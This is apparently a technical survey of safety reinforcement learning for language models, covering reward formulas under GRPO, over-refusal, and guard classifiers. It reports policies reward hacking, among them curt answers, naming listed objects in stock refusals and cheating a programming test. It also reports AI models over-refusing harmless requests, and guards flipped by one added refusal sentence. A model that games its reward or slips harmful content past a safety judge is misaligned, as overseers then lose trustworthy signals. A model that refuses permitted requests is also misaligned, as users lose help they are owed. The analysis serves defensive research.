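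Yao and colleagues attribute over-refusal to an asymmetric reward, in which the gap between refusing and answering is 6 points on harmful prompts but only 3 on harmless ones. This explanation is incomplete under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in scale. If half the rollouts refuse, the correct half gets an advantage of about +1 whether the prompt is harmful or harmless.

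A length penalty may explain some of the damage. All three rewards subtract 0.01 per word and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words. On a harmless prompt, the outcome-only reward gives 1.54 to a six-word reply and 0.60 to a 100-word answer, provided neither contains a refusal phrase or much repetition. When all eight rollouts answer, their rewards differ almost entirely because of length, and GRPO magnifies that difference. The policy may therefore have learned to give curt, generic answers as well as to refuse. That would fit the 32-billion-parameter results, where far more responses got worse than the judge classified as hacking. The answer-aware reward offsets the penalty by adding 1.5 points when a response uses a quarter of the reference's words, which is enough to cancel the penalty on a 150-word answer.

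With the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate rose in the ambiguous setting from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent for the smallest model and from 33.2 to 39.3 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward, not to the difficulty of the prompts. But the smallest model's rate rose almost as much with the answer-aware reward, from 25.5 to 30.6 per cent, even though that reward favours answering ambiguous prompts. Difficulty, or disagreement about the right response, probably also contributed.

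The judge's criteria for hacking cover needless refusals and unhelpful answers, but not helping with a harmful request. A policy that answered everything could therefore have a low hacking rate, although the 0-to-10 ratings would penalise it. When comparing two responses, the judge was also told which came from the baseline and which from the trained model, which may have influenced its ratings.

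The judge may also favour the answer-aware reward, because it has access to a reference response when it grades and the answer-aware reward gives higher scores to responses that resemble one. The judge, the policy and the model that wrote the training references all belong to the Qwen family, so they may favour similar responses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human check. Their comparisons between rewards are more reliable than the exact hacking rates, which should not be applied to text-only reasoning models.

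### Why checking for visual evidence did not help

The evidence-aware reward was meant to stop models from answering without using the image. For each training image, Qwen3.5-397B listed an average of 19 visible objects, people and actions. The reward then checked whether the response used words from the list. Yao and colleagues describe how a policy could exploit this by naming an object in a stock refusal without saying anything more about it, as in "I cannot assist. The image contains knives."

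The penalty for unlisted words also lowers the reward for answers that correctly describe something in words found in neither the reference nor the object list. A policy can avoid the penalty by repeating expected words, without understanding the image any better.

The evidence-aware reward increased the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points compared with the answer-aware reward. With 320 test prompts, 2.2 points is about seven responses, so the increase at any one size could be chance. But the rate increased at all four sizes, which makes chance less likely.

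On a separate chart-reading task, Yao and colleagues used a vision-language judge to check whether the response was grounded in the image, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in task as well as checker, so they do not isolate the checker's effect. For text-only safety training, the nearest equivalent would be a reward for mentioning words such as "risk" or "illegal" in the reasoning, which a policy could satisfy just as superficially.

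### Paying for one exact refusal

In a stress test, Yao and colleagues deliberately used an exploitable reward that ignored whether the prompt was harmful. It gave 5 points for the sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It also subtracted half a point for every five words beyond the first 15, so an ordinary 100-word answer scored −9.5.

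The study trained models with GRPO, DAPO and RLOO on 500 prompts for two epochs. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48 and 53 per cent across model sizes, while RLOO's was 67 to 68 per cent. DAPO's rate was 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters, 48.5 per cent at 4 billion and 45.5 per cent at 8 billion. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 86.1 per cent of responses to harmless prompts were worse after RLOO training than before it, compared with 73.9 per cent for DAPO.

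Yao and colleagues call GRPO the safest choice when the reward is unreliable, because its normalisation reduces the effect of extreme rewards. This is partly true. If one of eight short responses contains the exact sentence and scores 5 while the others score −1, its advantage is +6 under RLOO but +2.65 under GRPO. Raising its reward to 50 would increase the RLOO advantage to +51 and leave GRPO's unchanged. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that normalisation limits a single rollout's advantage, however extreme its reward.

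Dividing rewards by their standard deviation shrinks the differences between them only when they are widely spread. When a safety reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles each reward's difference from the mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when rewards were noisy and close together. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), which studies image generators, argues that the division can exaggerate advantages and that adjusting it could reduce reward hacking.

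The DAPO results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. DAPO normalises rewards the same way GRPO does, yet at 2 billion parameters it was exploited as badly as RLOO. Yao and colleagues credit its improvement in larger models to "decoupled clipping", which sets separate limits on increases and decreases in a token's probability. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the original DAPO limits as 0.28 for increases and 0.2 for decreases, but Yao and colleagues report a single value of 0.2. If they used it for both limits, the clipping was not decoupled. The RLOO runs also differed in including the KL penalty in the reward.

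A simpler explanation is that models learned the exploit more slowly with GRPO. In the smallest model, reward rose more slowly with GRPO than with the other two algorithms, and the runs were short. Longer training might have produced the same result. GRPO doesn't prevent reward hacking in general. Li and colleagues used it, with normalisation, to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a test that the model could cheat. After 80 steps, 24.2 per cent of the model's solutions passed the test by cheating.

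## Combining safety and helpfulness rewards within GRPO

To avoid training a model that refuses everything, developers have to reward helpfulness as well as safety. GRPO takes one number per rollout, so they must combine the two scores. The formula they choose doesn't fully determine the balance between the two, because GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the weights they set.

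### Four ways to combine two scores

Let s be an answer's safety score and h its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1.

- A weighted sum adds them: R = w<sub>s</sub>s + w<sub>h</sub>h.
- A product multiplies them: R = s × h. A gate is the all-or-nothing version, with R = h if s reaches a threshold and R = 0 otherwise.
- A minimum takes the lower score: R = min(s, h).
- A separate reward for each prompt type uses R = s on harmful prompts and R = h on harmless ones.

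Projects often combine safety and helpfulness rewards. In *DeShortcut-Align*, for example, Liu and colleagues grade responses to harmful and harmless prompts by different criteria, then multiply the result by a format score.

Suppose a user asks how car thieves usually work. OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, allows a broad overview of well-known methods but not detailed help. The scores below are invented.

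| Response | s | h | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Broad overview | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Working instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three formulas rank the overview first. The average scores the instructions only slightly below the refusal, and would score them above it if helpfulness had more than 1.125 times the weight of safety. The product and the minimum leave a wider relative gap, but they can make the same mistake. An answer with a safety score of 0.3 and full marks for helpfulness would earn 0.3 under either formula, which is more than the bare refusal earns.

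With separate rewards, the refusal scores highest, at 1.0, if the dataset labels the question harmful, and the working instructions score highest if it labels the question harmless.

### Why the prompt mix sets the balance

A developer using separate rewards might try to make the model safer by doubling the reward on harmful prompts. Under GRPO, this does nothing. All the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, and multiplying all their rewards by a positive constant c leaves the advantages unchanged:

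$$\frac{cR_i-\mathrm{mean}(cR)}{\mathrm{std}(cR)}=\frac{c\,\big(R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)\big)}{c\,\mathrm{std}(R)}=A_i$$

Normalisation gives each group the same total weight. In a group of eight, the squared advantages add up to eight, unless all the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. The balance between safety and helpfulness therefore depends on how many groups of each type have unequal rewards, which developers control mainly through the prompt mix. This fits the results from TARS, where a larger share of harmful prompts made the models safer but more likely to refuse. To change the balance without changing the mix, developers can scale the advantages for one prompt type after normalisation.

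*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* gives 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. If not for the small deductions for faulty rule lookups, giving 15 points would have had the same effect. Sensitive prompts earn 0.5 points for safety and 1.0 for compliance, and this weighting matters because both scores can vary within one group.

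Researchers on the same project found that the policy tended to look up safety rules too often, so they tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward when it did so on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 steps, Qwen3-4B had stopped looking up rules on those prompts altogether. Normalisation would explain why such a small penalty had so large an effect. If all eight answers are safe and helpful but four of them used a lookup, those four get a reward of 1.4 and the others get 1.5. The advantages are then −1 and +1, the same as with a penalty of a whole point.

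The project trained on about two harmful prompts for every five sensitive ones. Over-refusal was 15–17 per cent after the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning cut it to 4–6 per cent, about the same as before any safety training. Average safety rose from 66–74 per cent before safety training to about 99 per cent. However, Qwen3Guard both supplied most of the reward and measured these results, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

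### Why the reward with the larger spread dominates a sum

When a project adds two rewards, both vary within the same group, and the one that varies more has more influence. If the two are independent and have equal weight, the advantage is

$$A=\frac{(s-\bar s)+(h-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_h^2}}$$

where s̄ and h̄ are the group means and σ<sub>s</sub> and σ<sub>h</sub> the standard deviations. Suppose these are 0.40 for safety and 0.06 for helpfulness. The denominator is √(0.1600 + 0.0036), or about 0.404. Raising an answer's safety by one standard deviation adds 0.40/0.404, about 0.99, to its advantage. Raising its helpfulness by one standard deviation adds 0.06/0.404, about 0.15. Safety therefore accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the advantage, although the developer gave the two rewards equal weight.

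Differences in spread this large are realistic. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with several safety rewards in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Early in training, the standard deviation within a group was about 0.41 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.06 for probabilities from the same judge, excluding groups with no signal. Adding a yes-or-no safety verdict to a graded helpfulness score could easily produce the imbalance above.

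Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this result for large groups. With two rewards, the correlation between helpfulness and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{corr}(h,A)=\frac{\sigma_h^2+\mathrm{cov}(s,h)}{\sigma\,\sigma_h}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. The covariance is zero for independent rewards, but on harmful prompts the more helpful answer is often the less safe one, which makes it negative. If the two scores in the example had a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between helpfulness and the advantage would be −0.37. Training would then tend to make answers less helpful, even though the reward includes helpfulness at full weight.

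Ichihara and colleagues found that one reward dominated when they trained small chat models to translate English into Japanese. They added a score for accuracy to a score for readability, which varied more. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote the source text in easier English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's output over the original model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, that figure rose to 68.8 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to adding safety and helpfulness rewards, although translation has no equivalent of a harmful prompt.

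Large penalties can have a similar effect even when rewards are not summed. The hybrid reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives unsafe responses −10 or less and most safe responses their helpfulness score. If seven safe responses score about 1 and one unsafe response scores −10, the group's standard deviation is about 3.6, so an extra point of helpfulness adds only about 0.27 to a response's advantage. In a group of safe responses with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same point would add 2.

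The influence of each reward also changes from group to group. With a summed reward, a safety score shared by all eight answers cancels out, and helpfulness alone determines the advantages. Most developers would want this when the answers are all safe, but when they are all harmful, it reinforces the most helpful of them. A gate prevents this by giving all eight a reward of zero. Multiplying the rewards prevents it only when the safety scores are exactly zero. If all eight answers score 0.1 for safety, normalisation removes that common factor, and the most helpful answer gets as large an advantage as it would if they all scored 1.

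### Weighted sums in practice

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, a March 2025 study of Qwen2.5 chat models, used the simplest kind of sum. Its reward model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and the reward was

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k r_k$$

with every weight set to 1. The project trained on about 6,000 adversarial prompts, with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and kept 1,000 prompts for testing. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and actionability from 0.53 to 0.66. Politeness rose from 0.48 to 0.59 and meaningfulness from 0.61 to 0.65.

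The four scores therefore didn't have to trade off against each other, but this is weak evidence that summing them keeps a model both safe and helpful. The same reward model trained the policy and measured its improvement, and testing on adversarial prompts could not show whether the policy had begun to refuse harmless requests. Summing the scores is also risky because an unsafe answer can still earn three of the four points by being polite, meaningful and actionable.

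*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains reasoning models that use tools, also adds its rewards together. A judge gives up to 3 points for safe and appropriate behaviour, and a format check gives up to 2. A turn longer than 400 tokens loses (L − 400)/400 points, where L is its number of tokens. A 1,600-token turn therefore loses 3 points, as many as the judge can award. If the judge gives every rollout in a group a similar score, length and format will largely determine the advantages.

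### Normalising each reward first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a more general remedy. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within its group before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here r<sub>k,i</sub> is rollout i's score on reward k. GDPO then subtracts the mean of these advantages over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation, so they don't grow as a project adds more rewards. MO-GRPO used the first step a few months earlier. In the example with spreads of 0.40 and 0.06, a change of one standard deviation in either reward now moves the advantage by the same amount.

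GDPO also preserves some differences in reward that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, and one rollout fails both tests. If the other passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, so passing both tests counts for more.

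However, GDPO doesn't help in one case where Liu, Dong and colleagues say its advantages would be non-zero. Suppose two of three rollouts pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out. Safety training could easily produce such a group, with two safe but unhelpful refusals and one helpful but harmful answer. Unequal weights would break the tie, but the developer would still have to decide which reward matters more.

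The evidence for GDPO comes from tool use, mathematics and programming. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five training runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Correct formatting averaged 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on the AIME competition problems.

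| Model | Accuracy: untrained (%) | Accuracy: GRPO (%) | Accuracy: GDPO (%) | Too long: GRPO (%) | Too long: GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GRPO and GDPO both made the models much more concise but somewhat less accurate, and GDPO lost less accuracy. On the easier mathematics tests, the differences were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. In programming, GDPO improved pass rates with two rewards. With three, pass rates were similar, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

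A simpler change, removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, worked badly. In the tool-use task, the resulting model never produced the correct format.

The same study found that changing the weights often has little effect when one reward is much easier to earn. Both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. A gate that gave short answers the length reward only if they were also correct worked better. It raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

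In safety training, refusing is the easy way to earn reward, so a project could reward safety on harmless prompts only when the answer is also helpful. The same condition would be a mistake on harmful prompts unless the helpfulness score rewarded good refusals. No experiment in *GDPO* tests this approach.

Chen and colleagues tried GDPO in safety training on Qwen3-8B. The average safety error was 16.1 per cent with GDPO and 15.5 per cent with GRPO, so equalising the rewards gave no benefit there. They used GDPO as a baseline for their own method and may not have tuned it much.

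### A minimum on harmless prompts

That method, called Beacon, rewards safety alone on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, utility and honesty scores.

The minimum takes effect only when an answer's safety score is below the average of its scores. As in *QA-LIGN*, it then prevents good quality from making up for harm. Otherwise, the reward is that average, in which each score counts for a third.

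Beacon's extra KL penalty on harmless prompts is a separate term in the objective:

$$J_b(\theta)=J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)-\lambda_b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

J<sub>GRPO</sub> is the ordinary GRPO objective, π<sub>base</sub> is the model before safety training, and λ<sub>b</sub> is set to 1. The λ<sub>b</sub> term is outside the group normalisation, which cancels any scaling of the reward, so changing λ<sub>b</sub> changes the balance. The term also applies when all answers to a harmless prompt earn the same reward.

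An ablation on Qwen3-8B tested the two parts separately. All four versions below included Beacon's rollout filter and its supervised training on safe reference answers.

| Reward for each prompt type | KL penalty on harmless prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4 | 78.9 |
| No | Yes | 7.8 | 80.0 |
| Yes | No | 6.6 | 79.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2 | 80.6 |

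Each part roughly halved over-refusal on its own, and together they nearly eliminated it. But Beacon had caused much of the over-refusal they removed. Its safe reference answers had raised the rate from 10.2 to 14.4 per cent, while plain GRPO on the same model refused only 2.0 per cent of the harmless questions. The full method compares more favourably with plain GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where it refused 0.4 per cent and plain GRPO refused 25.6 per cent.

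The ablation's figures are also inconsistent. XSTest is one of four equal parts of the average safety error, so over-refusal of 14.4 per cent would alone make that average at least 3.6 per cent, but the paper reports 2.36 per cent for that version. Combining the two parts plausibly helps, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Adding helpfulness to a judge's probabilities

Lee and colleagues tested a helpfulness term more directly. They used GRPO to train two chat models without reasoning traces, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their judge, Jev, is a commercial model that outputs the probability of an answer to a fixed question. The training set was 40 per cent harmful prompts, 30 per cent borderline prompts and 30 per cent ordinary instructions.

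If p<sub>harm</sub> is the probability that a response is harmful and p<sub>ref</sub> the probability that it is a refusal, the basic reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1-p_{\mathrm{harm}} & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ 1-p_{\mathrm{ref}} & \text{for any other prompt}\end{cases}$$

The second version keeps the reward for harmful prompts but changes the reward for all others to

$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4}-p_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

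where E[h] is Jev's expected rating of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Dropping the constant 1 makes no difference to GRPO, so the only real change is the addition of the helpfulness rating. When none of the answers to an ordinary request is a refusal, the basic reward barely distinguishes a good answer from a poor one. The second version can.

Lee and colleagues trained each version twice, with different random seeds, and the table gives both results after 300 steps. OR-Bench-Hard is a harder subset of OR-Bench's borderline prompts. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

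| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success (%) | Win rate against base model (%) | OR-Bench-Hard refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7 | 50 | 28.7 |
| Llama, basic reward | 4.0 / 15.3 | 22.7 / 34.1 | 25.6 / 15.7 |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 59.4 / 53.2 | 42.8 / 22.9 |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0 | 50 | 17.9 |
| Qwen, basic reward | 5.3 / 4.7 | 16.8 / 19.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 |
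| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 44.1 / 46.5 | 70.2 / 26.6 |

The helpfulness term most clearly improved ordinary answers. The basic reward made both models much worse at following instructions. With the helpfulness term added, Llama followed them better than it had before training, and Qwen only slightly worse. The trained models' answers were shorter than the originals', so any preference the judge had for longer answers doesn't explain the improvement.

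The attack success rate was lower with the helpfulness term in three of the four comparisons, but in Qwen's second run it rose from 4.7 to 11.7 per cent.

The term did not reliably reduce over-refusal. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose in both Llama runs and one Qwen run, and fell sharply in the other Qwen run. Both Qwen models still refused more than the original, even though the reward penalised refusals of borderline prompts. A helpfulness score can therefore improve the answers a model gives without making it better at deciding which requests to answer. Two seeds are too few to show how large the effect on refusals is. Lee and colleagues also note that results often varied more between checkpoints of one run than between rewards at a single checkpoint.

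The prompt mix might explain part of the problem. Adaptive Safe Context Learning used a smaller share of harmful prompts and reduced refusals on the same benchmark to 5–7 per cent. Its models also had supervised training first, reasoned and looked up rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix. The KL penalties also differed, with a coefficient of 0.001 in *Jev-as-a-Reward* and 1 for Beacon's extra penalty on harmless prompts. Neither project tested whether a stronger penalty on harmless prompts would have fixed Lee and colleagues' models.

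### When the prompt label is wrong

Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts only work if the prompts are labelled correctly. If a dataset labels a harmless question harmful, TARS and both versions of the Jev reward score only the safety of the response, so a refusal can earn the maximum reward. The error affects every rollout in the group each time the prompt is used. Normalisation gives equal weight to all groups whose rewards differ between rollouts, so a mislabelled group pushes the model towards refusal as strongly as a correctly labelled one pushes it towards helping.

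The opposite error, where a dataset labels a harmful request harmless, can be more dangerous. TARS then rewards the answer that its helpfulness model prefers, and the Jev reward favours full compliance. Beacon's minimum offers some protection because a low safety score still limits the reward. But its KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model on that prompt, and the original model may have answered it.

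Better labelling can't remove every error, because some requests have no clear label. Yuan and colleagues call intent "relatively subjective" and give the example of a user who asks for help exploiting a buffer overflow. The intent classifier they used to group their test results tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Training on such labels would teach a model to refuse some legitimate security work.

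OpenAI's alternative is to score what the answer contains. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues used the product

$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

The safety score s<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the written policy, 0 for a severe violation, and a value in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h<sub>i</sub> counts both direct help with the request and indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. Without credit for indirect help, a plain refusal of a malicious request could score zero, the same as a harmful answer.

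This approach doesn't need labels for harmful or harmless intent, but each prompt has a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, that determines which written policy applies. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the policy requires a refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed. The reward models therefore have to assess intent that a label would have specified in advance, and their errors directly affect training.

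Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on reasoning models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. On dual-use prompts, which are the hardest to label, the model trained on the product of the safety and helpfulness rewards was safer than the one trained to refuse. The two models were about equally safe on harmless and malicious prompts.

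## Harmful answers that guard classifiers reward

A phrase list gives full reward to an answer that apologises and then complies. A guard classifier reads the whole answer, but Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guards often miss the harmful part. The researchers added one sentence of refusal to each of a set of responses that people had labelled harmful, leaving the rest unchanged. With three such sentences to try, they reversed more than half of the correct verdicts of WildGuard, which several projects use to give rewards or measure results.

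### How a guard learns to trust refusals

The likely cause is the guards' training data. WildGuard's training set, WildGuardMix, includes 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Feng and colleagues counted how often each combination of labels occurs among these responses.

| Response to a harmful prompt | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10,651 | 0 |
| Complies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

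All the refusals are labelled harmless, and 78 per cent of the compliant answers are labelled harmful. A guard that only checked for a refusal would get 89 per cent of these examples right. The data contain no response that refuses and then helps anyway, so a guard trained on them never has to distinguish such a response from one that only refuses. Each label may well be correct, since a response that only refuses does no harm.

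The gap comes from how the dataset was built. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) sent each prompt to a range of models with an added instruction to either refuse or comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the team recategorised those that didn't match the instruction. They also had GPT-4 write some harder cases, mostly compliant answers with warnings or caveats, but most of these answered harmless prompts. GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner family of guards, has nearly the same gap, with only 114 harmful responses among its 19,750 refusals.

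### What one added sentence does

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, adding a sentence to the start of each response. The three refusal sentences were "I cannot fulfill your request", the same sentence with an apology in front, and a greeting followed by a refusal. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris", showed how often any added text changed the verdict. The table counts a verdict as flipped if at least one of the three sentences changed it from harmful to harmless.

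| Guard | Caught before the change (%) | Flipped by a refusal (%) | Flipped by a control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
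| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard caught 67.4 per cent of the 282 responses when they were unaltered, but only 29.7 per cent of the 282 no matter which refusal was added.

The effect depends on the meaning of the sentence as well as its words. "Fulfill your request" flipped none of WildGuard's verdicts, "I cannot" flipped 4.6 per cent, and the full apology and refusal flipped 37.7 per cent. The refusal doesn't have to come first. On a second test set, from Aegis2, it flipped 55 per cent of WildGuard's verdicts when placed at the start and 59 per cent when placed at the end.

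Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. With the refusal at the end of the WildGuardTest responses, the smallest Qwen3Guard changed its classification on 16.7 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter version on 3.6 per cent. A project that picks the smallest guard to save compute may therefore lose more robustness than the guard's F1 score suggests.

The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 data, and refusals flipped their verdicts only slightly more often than control sentences did. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 17,368 prompt-response pairs, including 5,200 responses that Gemma-2-27B wrote under an instruction to refuse unsafe prompts. According to Feng and colleagues, these responses also explain the harm, offer other help or move the conversation to a safer topic. Training on them exposes a guard to many kinds of safe response,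 so a stock refusal is a less useful clue. This explanation is plausible but untested. Feng and colleagues did not publish label counts for Aegis2 or train the same model on both kinds of data, so other differences between the guards may account for some of the gap.

### From a wrong verdict to a wrong reward

Suppose a harmful prompt yields eight harmful answers, and the guard passes two of them because they open with a refusal. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training would reinforce refusing and complying in the same answer.

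A guard's refusal label offers only partial protection, because a refusal sentence can change the harm label or the refusal label without changing the other. When a sentence flipped WildGuard's harm label, it also made WildGuard label the answer a refusal 62 per cent of the time. In Self-RedTeam, the attack-and-defence game that trains with these labels, getting both labels wrong on a harmful prompt would change the defender's reward from −2 to +2.

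For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the harm and refusal labels flipped together only 19 per cent of the time. The hybrid reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* penalises unsafe responses and refusals, so an answer that flipped only the harm label would avoid both penalties and receive its full helpfulness score. Such answers may be rare, because refusals seldom fooled the 8-billion-parameter guard. However, the hybrid reward used the 4-billion-parameter version, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

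They did test a repair that leaves the guard's weights unchanged except for switching some parts off. For WildGuard, the method works as follows.

1. Collect 300 pairs of a harmful response and a refusal sentence that flips the guard's verdict, along with 150 ordinary refusals and compliant answers.
2. Attach an on-off switch to every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward layers, the two main kinds of component in the network.
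3. Train the switches so that the components left on reproduce the guard's original output on the ordinary examples, while the components switched off would, on their own, reproduce the mistaken verdicts.
4. Permanently set the second group to zero.

This removed 8.6 per cent of WildGuard's components and cut its flip rate from 37.7 to 2.9 per cent. Its F1 score for detecting harm was almost unchanged, at 76.3 compared with 75.9, and it still detected real refusals. Across seven guards, the average flip rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, though the smaller GuardReasoner still flipped on 11.7 per cent. The repair also worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of a response, although Feng and colleagues had not trained the switches on those positions.

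The repair takes a few hours on one GPU, so an open project could run it. But the main tests used the same three sentences that had produced the training pairs. A policy in reinforcement learning can generate any wording, and Feng and colleagues did not use a repaired guard as a reward.

Replacing the guard classifier with a general language model would not necessarily remove the problem. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges on pairs of responses that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. The judges were asked which response was safer, and the right answer was always a tie. Nine judges favoured the response with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. A judge that scores one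 response at a time, as most GRPO projects require, might react differently.

### Testing a judge while a policy trains against it

Feng and colleagues edited finished responses, whereas Lee and colleagues, in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, examined whether a policy would find a judge's weaknesses by itself. Their main judge was Jev, which the company TypeSafe launched in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes Jev as a model that makes fast, structured decisions for software and writes no text. Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether each response "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society" and got back a probability.

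As in their tests of a helpfulness term, they used GRPO on the Llama and Qwen chat models, and the basic reward for a harmful prompt was one minus the probability of harm. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or 76,800 rollouts in all. Two further Llama runs used WildGuard's probabilities instead of Jev's. A run took about six hours on one H200 GPU, and the Jev calls cost about $2.

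Lee and colleagues used two reference judges. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored every rollout, and they counted only its "unsafe" label as harmful. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored every response to a harmful prompt and a fifth of the other responses.

The study mainly examines harmful responses that the training judge, Jev, labels safe with high confidence. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm. Before training, Lee and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.93, the lowest at which at least 95 per cent of Jev's confident verdicts on 100 test responses were correct. A "confident miss" is a harmful response that Jev labels safe with confidence of at least 0.93, so its reward is also at least 0.93. Some versions of the reward sent less confident verdicts to a second judge, but confident misses would never be sent to it.

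### Errors in one direction

Before any training, Lee and colleagues ran Jev on human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2 per cent) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Because its confident errors were all too lenient, a policy trained against Jev can gain reward by producing the kinds of harmful response it passes.

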